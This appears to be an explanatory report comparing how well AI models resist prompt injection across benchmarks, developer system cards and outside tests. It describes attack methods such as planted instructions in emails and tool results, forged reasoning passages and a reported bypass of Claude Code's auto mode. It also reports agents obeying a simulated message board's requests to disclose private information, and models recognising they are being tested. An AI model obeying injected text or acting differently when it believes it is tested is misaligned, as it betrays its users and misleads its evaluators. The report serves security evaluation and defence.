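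PromptArmor sells security services to companies that use AI, so it benefits if agents look easy to attack. It also advertises FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. These are reasons to be cautious about the high overall rates, but they don't explain why one developer's model would score better than another's.

### An attacker that adapts to each model

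FrontierBreach's attacks seem to be fixed in advance. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against an attacker that adapts. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and four of the models are Google's.

In each of the 100 scenarios, an agent is finishing a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the injection succeeds if the agent uses an unrelated tool, for example to record someone's blood pressure. The researchers chose goals that weren't obviously harmful because they wanted to test only whether a model obeys injected instructions. A model may refuse to leak a password because it recognises the danger, even if it would obey other injected instructions.

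The attacker is 16 copies of a language model working in eight teams of two. Each copy can try 20 injections per scenario, for a total of up to 320. The copies can see the best attempts so far and share notes on what works. The table shows the proportion of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
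|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the other models, but it looked unbreakable only against weak attackers. A copy of Argon used as the attacker broke it in a third of the scenarios.

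Google's researchers compared their company's models with competitors' models, but some of their choices put Google's models at a disadvantage. They switched off the safeguards that normally surround Gemini, and the attackers started with tactics that had worked on an older Gemini. They tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results don't show whether Argon resists this attacker better than GPT-6 Astra or Claude does.

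### Government tests of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards, so the model's own resistance matters more. CAISI has tested several such models from China. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes an earlier evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. In some cases, attackers got them to send phishing emails, run malware or give away the user's login details.

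CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favourable to the Chinese model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office, with malicious instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and documents. For the first test, CAISI collected 31 public attacks. It used one set of scenarios to find the attack that worked best on each model for each goal and location, then measured that attack's success on a separate set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

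In the second test, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. The test covered only one attack goal and one injection location, with five runs per model. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models is especially hard to interpret because some of it may come from the American models' safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets and the open-weight models with none added, to match what someone running them at home or in an office would have. This is a sensible way to compare a buyer's options.

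FrontierBreach supports CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.2 above DeepSeek, with attack success rates of 39.0% for GLM-5.2 and 49.5% and 51.4% for the two DeepSeek V4 models. GLM-5.2 ranks much lower in a July 2026 index from F5, another security company. On its scale, where higher is better, *Chinese open-weight AI models* reports 46.58 for GLM-5.2, 73.80 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and 81.13 for a Qwen3.5 model. But F5's index combines prompt injections with jailbreaks, so a model that resists injections well could still lose points for answering harmful questions.

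### Whether the rankings agree

When the differences between models are large, the tests mostly rank them in the same order. Gemini 4 Argon did much better than Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in both FrontierBreach and Google's test. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in FrontierBreach and on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competition, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

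The absolute rates differed widely between the two tests. Attacks succeeded against GLM-5.3 in 37.1% of cases in FrontierBreach and 99% in Google's test, and against Argon in 4.3% and 34%. The tests used different attacks, goals and numbers of attempts, so neither figure can be treated as a model's true rate.

A model's rank can also change between tests, as GPT-5's did. In the Gray Swan competition, OpenAI's models were among the more resistant. But *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on long computing jobs, such as debugging software and setting up servers, and GPT-5 had the fourth-highest attack success rate, 26.3%. It often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in its task, and it finished the user's job in 94.3% of the attacked runs. The two tests made quite different demands, because agents in the competition had only to respond to one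 message, and GPT-5 did so with reasoning switched off.

INFUSE used 56 kinds of attack, all fixed in advance. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the 3.2% as a sign of robustness, because a spending limit cut many of Sonnet's runs short. The scoring method also affected the ranking. The main scores came from a language model that read the record of each run. When a program looked for concrete evidence instead, such as a stolen file, the rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 11.4%, higher than the 8.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

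Nguyen and colleagues ran all 19 models in one simple harness. When they replayed 456 of the successful attacks in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 still worked. In Claude Code, 28% of the attacks on Haiku 4.5 still worked, compared with 19% of those on GPT-4o-mini, which had been far easier to attack in the first harness. A ranking from one harness may therefore not hold in another, although the Haiku figure comes from only 25 attacks. Cisco's Conley and Chang (2026) similarly found, in *Proprietary Problems*, that models ranked differently when tested with single messages than with longer conversations.

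### Newer and larger models

Newer models often do better than their predecessors. In FrontierBreach, xAI's rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, and OpenAI's fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's newest model was also its most resistant by far in Kurakin and colleagues' test.

But a newer model can also be less robust. Attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro in 50.0% of FrontierBreach cases, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3. In INFUSE, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (41.9% compared with 17.6%), although the two models didn't face the same number of attacks. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Claude Opus 5 in FrontierBreach.

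A developer's past results don't reliably predict how robust its newer models will be either. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training recipe mattered more than its general ability, a reasonable conclusion for the models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. But Google has since gone from last place in that competition to first in FrontierBreach. Grok 4 was one of the more resistant models when Gray Swan reran the attacks, while Grok 4.5 came last in FrontierBreach.

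The evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the largest model did best in the competition and the smallest did worst. Among open models in INFUSE, the larger Llama and Gemma models had lower attack success rates than the smaller ones, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a higher rate than the 14-billion one (25.7% against 20.9%). *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) also tested Qwen2.5 and found that the rate rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy on ordinary tasks, had a rate of 27.1%.

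Larger models can also resist injections in a way that makes them less useful. *SecFid*, the project page for Hermon and colleagues' research on dropped text, scores models separately on not obeying an injection and on keeping the surrounding content intact. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided obeying in 85.2% of cases, compared with 69.3% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, but kept the content intact in only 67.7%, compared with 77.3% for Haiku. Gemini 3 Flash was more secure than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite without this loss of content.

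The most extreme comparison of model sizes comes from a forum post. Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person AI alignment company, made more than 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models over three days. In most attempts, the user asked about the weather, and the tool's result contained an instruction to print a meaningless phrase. Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, followed the injected instruction in 80 of 90 attempts. Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion, did so in none of its 90 attempts and still answered every question about the weather.

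This refutes the idea that a large model must be safer than a small one, but it doesn't support Fisher's stronger claim that size has no effect, because the two models come from different developers. Comparisons within a single family gave conflicting results. The 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss each obeyed in 80 of 90 attempts, so neither had much room to do worse. Among Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, the smallest obeyed in 30 of 32 attempts, the middle one in 75 of 90 and the largest in 31 of 90. Fisher thinks Nvidia may have put more work into protecting its largest model.

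The test also has weaknesses, several of which Fisher acknowledges. Fisher repeated each attack only six times per model and had to correct four errors in the scoring and design. Mistral Large 3 uses only a fraction of its 675 billion parameters for each token, so the total overstates its working size.

An injection that asks for a harmless phrase can also look like a test to the model. A large Qwen model recognised the injection in 62 of 86 trials but still obeyed it 39 times, in some cases after reasoning that the tester wanted it to. When Fisher instead tried to make models refund $500 to a stranger, Mistral Large 3 complied in 2 of 9 attempts and the smaller gpt-oss-120b in 5 of 9.

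### Whether known training goes with low scores

Several models known to have been trained against injections are not among the most robust, so this training is probably not the main reason for the differences between models.

The Gray Swan competition included the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open-weight models, which were generally less resistant than Claude or OpenAI's models. Their sample for the rerun contained 217 successful attacks on Meta-SecAlign. Since the sample included at most nine from each scenario, participants must have broken the model in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that didn't require it to read images. This fits its poor results against adaptive attacks in the controlled experiments.

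GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more surprising, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from GPT-Red. Sol's rate in FrontierBreach was 33.3%, about the same as Kimi K3's. FrontierBreach's office tasks may differ too much from the situations GPT-Red was trained on, or medium effort may have given the model too little time to detect the attacks.

However, models from Google and OpenAI have the three lowest rates in FrontierBreach, and both companies use adversarial training. They also have more money and larger security teams than most of their competitors, so the low rates could have other causes. GPT-5.6 Sol's results don't show that the training failed either, since the model might have done much worse without it. Testing this would require a copy of the model trained without GPT-Red's injections, which only OpenAI could make.

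## What developers report about their own models, and what outsiders found

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own measurements of how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed 0.05% of the time against one kind of injection. Nine days later Anthropic published a test in which attackers had a 20.0% chance of succeeding against the same model. Both figures are probably right, because the two companies measured different things.

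### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

A low failure rate against GPT-Red is evidence of robustness only if GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-Red's strength on an internal copy of the Gray Swan competition, whose scenarios and goals were not used in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, an older model, GPT-Red found a successful injection in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

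In Nasr and colleagues' tests, human attackers did better than the software. But that software was an ordinary language model running a search, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to attack. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts each side made, so some of the gap between 84% and 13% may be due to one side making more attempts.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, a vending machine in its office that was installed by the company Andon Labs and run by an AI agent. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulated agent to practise on, then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced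 the results.

In another test, GPT-Red, which OpenAI specially trained as an attacker, tried to make a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini leak sensitive data in ten scenarios. It succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, a strong general-purpose model given the same task, and used fewer tokens.

### What training on its attacks achieved

GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's injections, was much harder to break. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the operator. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. The news site VentureBeat dates GPT-5.5's system card to 23 April, so that earlier model was probably not GPT-5.5.

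An early version of GPT-Red discovered forged passages of reasoning that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. OpenAI found no loss in Sol's ordinary abilities and checked that the model hadn't simply become quicker to refuse legitimate requests.

The 0.05% score comes from tests against GPT-Red, which also supplied the attacks used in training, though OpenAI kept the test situations out of training. GPT-Red could revise an injection in response to Sol's answers, but its weights had never been updated against Sol because OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6. An attacker trained against Sol might well do better, as the reinforcement-learning attacks on SecPO's rivals did.

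### Anthropic's test of its rivals

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the scores from Anthropic's own test on the indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers, including Anthropic. It follows on from the competition described earlier but uses 28 new scenarios, in which agents write code, operate a computer or use other tools. People competed to find injections that would make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of their attacks, selected because they tended to work on more than one model.

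The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | ASR@15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
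| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns against comparing its results directly with those of the other models, because the competition that supplied the attacks had included Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude's lead in these tests deserves some suspicion because Anthropic chose to report this benchmark, had helped to build it, and ran all the models itself. However, Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards and its rivals through their public services, which may have had some, so that choice didn't favour Claude. Other developers also had ties to Gray Swan's work, since Dziemian and colleagues include staff from OpenAI and Meta.

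The best evidence that Anthropic treated Sol fairly is that OpenAI's own published result for Sol is somewhat worse than Anthropic's. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 27.0% for Sol on a larger version of the same benchmark, with 1,810 attacks.

### How both reports can be true

The rate in Anthropic's test is 400 times the one OpenAI announced. Two differences in what the companies counted explain most of that.

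The 0.05% covers direct injections only. Sol's average failure rate against indirect injections, such as those in hostile emails and web pages, was 3.77%, about 75 times the direct rate. OpenAI gave this figure in a 3 August update to the GPT-5.6 system card, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The 20.0% rate is for an attacker who gets 15 attempts. For a single indirect injection attempt, Anthropic measured a rate of 3.1% for Sol and OpenAI measured 3.77%, so the two companies' results don't contradict each other.

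The close match is partly luck, because the attacks came from very different sources. GPT-Red wrote OpenAI's attacks, while people wrote those in the IPI benchmark, mostly without Sol in mind. This difference affects how the three GPT-5.6 models compare with one another. TechRepublic gives rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna against GPT-Red's indirect injections. Luna did best there by a small margin, but it did worst on the IPI benchmark, with more than twice Sol's rate.

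One possible explanation is that training on GPT-Red's attacks brought all three models to a similar level against GPT-Red, and that unfamiliar attacks exposed differences that this training hadn't removed. Nobody has tested this. A buyer choosing between Sol and Luna would pick a different model depending on which set of figures they used.

Measured progress also depends on the attacks used. Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5 on the IPI benchmark (20.0% compared with 20.8%), although OpenAI had reported a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest direct test. Both results can be correct, since one comparison covers indirect injections and the other direct ones, probably with different older models. But for agents that read other people's text, the new training evidently helped much less than the sixfold reduction suggested.

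### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI continued to train against GPT-Red's attacks and in September reported better results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections on OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

This time the outside benchmark also showed a large improvement. When Gray Swan ran the 1,810 attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, roughly a threefold reduction. The failure rate on OpenAI's internal test fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The internal test counts single attempts, so the two reductions aren't strictly comparable, but a larger reduction on that test is what one would expect if a model improves most against the kind of attack it trains on.

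Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on, so the improvement may not all be due to the model. But Astra was also much more resistant than Sol on PromptArmor's FrontierBreach, which uses different attacks.

Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so the tests show whether resistance carries over to unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI describes no such split for its injection tests. The Gray Swan score is the nearest equivalent, and it is more useful than OpenAI's injection tests for predicting what an unfamiliar attacker would achieve.

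In the same document, OpenAI reports another result relevant to injection, though it lists it under alignment. An agent had a browsing task and no internet connection, but it could reach a simulated message board where posts encouraged it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

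Those posts are instructions in third-party material, so this is an indirect prompt injection by the usual definition. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out bad behaviour, and the 52% does not measure how often Sol would meet such a board in practice. But it is much higher than the 3.77% that OpenAI reported for the same model under prompt injection.

A later model can lose some of its predecessor's gains. While testing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out in November, OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly fixed the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any internal score harder to interpret.

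### One developer, four different rankings

The IPI benchmark mixes several kinds of agent. Anthropic also publishes separate results for coding, for operating a computer through its screen, and for using a web browser, and its models rank quite differently in these. The figures below are for models with reasoning on and no additional safeguards. The last three columns give the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

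| Model | IPI benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 200 attempts | Browser, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

Mythos 5 came second on the IPI benchmark, but attackers succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 came last of the four on the benchmark but first in both coding and browsing. Choosing a model for a browser agent from the benchmark scores alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

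The result for Mythos 5 is also relevant to people who use Fable 5. Anthropic releases each model of this class in two forms, and the Fable version is the same model with more safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those safeguards address dangerous subjects, not injections, so there is no obvious reason for Fable 5 to be much harder to hijack in a browser than Mythos 5.

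The attackers in these tests also differed. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an attacking tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In the coding test, Anthropic reused attacks developed with Shade against earlier models, so they had not been refined against Opus 5. In the computer-use test, Anthropic ran Shade directly on the test cases. Professional testers created the browser attacks, and a program checked whether each had worked.

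In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Models can improve quickly within a single setting. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, no injection worked in a narrow coding environment. But when the model operated a system through a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt an injection had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, according to VentureBeat. That percentage matches 11 of 14 scenarios, and five months later Opus 5 failed in one of 14. If the scenarios were the same, the improvement is very large, though the attacks may have changed.

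Anthropic had also run a public bounty programme in which people attacked its newest model directly, and it published the results in earlier system cards. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when the model came out, so the Opus 5 system card had no results from people who could attack the finished model at will.

### Who discloses what

Few developers publish this much detail. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they differed on almost every point a security team would want to compare. The table combines VentureBeat's findings on Google and Meta with information from newer Anthropic and OpenAI documents. The Google entry covers Gemini 3 and the Meta entry covers Llama, both of which are older than the companies' current models.

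| Developer and model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Connectors to email and other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Own figure | Own figure | Own figure | No separate figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Only in a combined score | Only in a combined score | No separate figure | Test dropped |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No absolute rate | No absolute rate | No absolute rate | No absolute rate |
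| Meta, Llama | Guardrails only | Guardrails only | Guardrails only | Guardrails only |

OpenAI dropped its tests of connectors, search and function calls because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. This is sensible, because a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them, but buyers can no longer use these tests to compare one release with the next. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks also doesn't prove that the setting is safe, as the adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign showed.

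OpenAI's single average for indirect injections has a similar drawback, since it could hide an unusual weakness in browsers if Astra had one, as Mythos 5 did. The biggest gap in the table is for connectors, which give an agent access to a user's email, files and calendar. OpenAI's own example of prompt injection involves this kind of access, with an assistant reading someone's inbox.

VentureBeat reported in March that Google claimed increased resistance to prompt injections for Gemini 3 but gave no absolute rates. Google published far more for Gemini 4 Argon, with a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi calls the model's resistance to injection "world class", but also found many scores in the report impossible to interpret. Zvi noticed, too, that Google sometimes switched the older model it used for comparison, so that Argon always came out ahead.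 Hindustan Times' *AI and cybersecurity weekly* reports that Google said at the launch it had made Argon resilient to injections, but gives no figure.

Google's clearest result on Argon still comes from Kurakin and colleagues, whose attackers eventually broke it in a third of the scenarios. Few companies publish such an unflattering result about their best model. Writing for Google's security team, Gavish (2026) also acknowledges in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you solve and then move on from.

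The figures available for Meta in June measured add-on guardrails, which had cut the attack success rate to 1.75% on a public benchmark. VentureBeat objects that such a figure measures the guardrails, not the model in a product that people use. Meta has since moved on to its Muse models, which outsiders have tested. Muse Spark had the best score of any non-Claude model in Anthropic's test, and the newer Muse Wonder came sixth of 22 in FrontierBreach.

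### Gray Swan's public tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes one for indirect prompt injection. A single organisation now runs the same test on models from many developers and publishes the results. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

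Gray Swan is not fully independent of AI developers, however. It also runs private tests for them, supplied the Shade tool that Anthropic uses, and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. The first results show no sign that these ties led to favourable treatment. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model in the injection test, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which cites TechCrunch.

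Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for Carbon, and Claude models came close behind. The two Gemini models also took the first two places in FrontierBreach, with Carbon first. Outside tests therefore support Google's claim that Argon resists injections well, at least against existing attacks that weren't tailored to it. The 34% reported by Kurakin and colleagues is the better guide to what a patient attacker could do.

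UA.News also reports that open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. FrontierBreach and the Gray Swan competition found the same.

Other outsiders report much worse results. In August, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and each model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, a company that sells AI security, and their test came out before GPT-6 Astra. A test with failure rates above 50% can hardly be the same sort as those that produced Anthropic's 2.0% or OpenAI's 3.77%. The results do show that a tester who sets out to write difficult scenarios can make any of these models look bad.

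### The test of auto mode, and what came after it

Developers also report on whole products, where safeguards surround the model. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards is auto mode, which lets an agent work largely unattended. One part inspects incoming material for anything that looks like an injected instruction. Another part, a classifier, blocks actions that look dangerous before the agent takes them, so an injection has to get past both.

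Anthropic reports that, with auto mode on, the browser attacks described earlier failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios. In a commissioned test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, all 720 attack attempts also failed. Anthropic then made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

Within weeks, Johann Rehberger, a well-known prompt-injection researcher, reported a successful attack. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, repeats his claim that it works 80% of the time. The attack planted malicious code among files the agent collected while working, and a seemingly harmless action then ran it. Willison doesn't say how many runs the 80% is based on, so it may be only a rough estimate.

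In a few runs, the auto mode safeguard made matters worse. Its classifier let the malicious program start, and when Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the program, the classifier blocked the command as dangerous.

Willison reports no reply from Anthropic. Three days after the original post, he added a reader's correction that this wasn't a prompt injection in the classic sense, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. The attacker had arranged the agent's environment so that the agent's ordinary work caused the damage. The attack resembles the planted data in Choi and colleagues' study, which also contained no instruction for a model to ignore.

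Rehberger's result doesn't strictly contradict the 720 failed attempts, because those tested whether the agent would follow planted instructions. But the user's computer still ended up running someone else's code. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction could still have fallen for this attack, which limits how much any of the training methods discussed so far could have helped.

Rehberger advises running an unattended agent in a container or virtual machine, restricting its network access, monitoring it, and keeping passwords, keys and personal files where it can't access them. Willison endorses this advice, which doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

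## How test conditions change the score

In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5, attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on and 11 with it off. Anthropic's system card contains many pairs like this, in which the model and tasks stay the same and one condition changes. These pairs make it easier to see the effect of a single condition than comparisons between companies, which usually change several at once.

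### Number of attempts

In the coding test, attackers made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all, and 0.56% of them succeeded against Opus 5. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the share of scenarios with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67,

or about 27 of the 40. The attackers actually broke 13 (32.5%). Their 45 or so successes were clustered in those 13 scenarios, and the rest withstood all 200 attempts.

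The formula overestimates the chance of at least one success whenever some scenarios are easier to break than others. Over 200 attempts, raising a scenario's chance of success per attempt from zero to 1% raises its chance of at least one success from zero to 87%. Raising the chance per attempt from 10% to 11% changes almost nothing, because that scenario was already nearly certain to break.

Clustering was even stronger in the computer-use test. The rate per attempt was almost the same, 0.54%, and the formula predicts about 9 broken scenarios out of 14, but attackers broke only one. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on the auto mode probes that inspect incoming material, the share of coding attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes could be chance, but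 a company could truthfully have reported either an improvement or a decline, depending on which measure it used.

Some jailbreak research has badly mixed up these measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) exam, ines an experiment in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The second got one response. Even with a 1% chance of success per response, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the experiment didn't show which method was better.

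Researchers sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against the same model, though with a different judge. In a related experiment, the average chance that a single response would comply stayed at about 20% across most settings. More randomness gave some requests that had almost never succeeded a small chance of success, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 responses.

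The number of responses each attack can generate can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Against one model, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses and the story attack could generate only one. When each could generate up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 percentage points. The researchers also changed how the rewriting search was organised between the two comparisons, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

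### Reasoning

Anthropic tested most of its models with reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, without additional safeguards.

| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| | Off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| | Off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
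| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| | Off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | On | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the attack success rate in coding by more than half but nearly doubled it in the browser. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but one guess is that the browser attacks contained arguments that became more convincing when the model thought about them. For Opus 5, reasoning made little difference anywhere, and in coding and computer use the rate was slightly lower without it. Sonnet 5 clearly benefited from reasoning only in computer use.

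Other researchers also found that the effect of reasoning varies. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models against fixed injections in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, the full paper on the SecFid benchmark. On average, the share of injections the models resisted rose by 6.3 percentage points with low reasoning effort, 9.1 with medium and 12.6 with high. GPT-5.4 improved from 74.0% to 91.4% at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 85.2% to 87.8%, and low effort made it slightly worse. In the SecPO study, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning barely affected the undefended Qwen3.6-27B. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time without reasoning and 26.7% with it.

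The Gray Swan competition ran most models with reasoning off, and FrontierBreach ran every model it tested at medium reasoning effort. A company that uses the same models at high effort may get quite different results, and it can't adjust the published scores to account for the difference.

### The kind of task

Injection attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded 66 times as often in the browser as in coding. For Opus 5, the browser rate was about seven times the coding rate. Sonnet 5 was weakest in computer use, so the order of difficulty also differs between models.

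Differences between the attacks may explain more of these gaps than the browser itself does, because a program generated the coding attacks and professional testers wrote the browser ones. Anthropic also chose browser scenarios in which the agent was certain to see the injection. This is a sensible way to test whether a model obeys what it reads, because an agent could otherwise score well just by never opening the page with the attack.

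The software that runs the model can also matter. Chen and colleagues compressed Qwen3.6-27B to fit on one graphics card by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against the undefended model fell from 26.9% to 11.2%. Compression this mild seldom changes a model much, but the compressed version also ran in a different program, which may have formatted the prompts differently. The SecPO-trained model scored 0% with and without compression. Comparing a compressed undefended model with an uncompressed defended one would therefore underestimate the effect of the training.

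### Safeguards

With auto mode on, the share of browser attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 fell from 3.7% to zero. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios at the 95% confidence level, and that range applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

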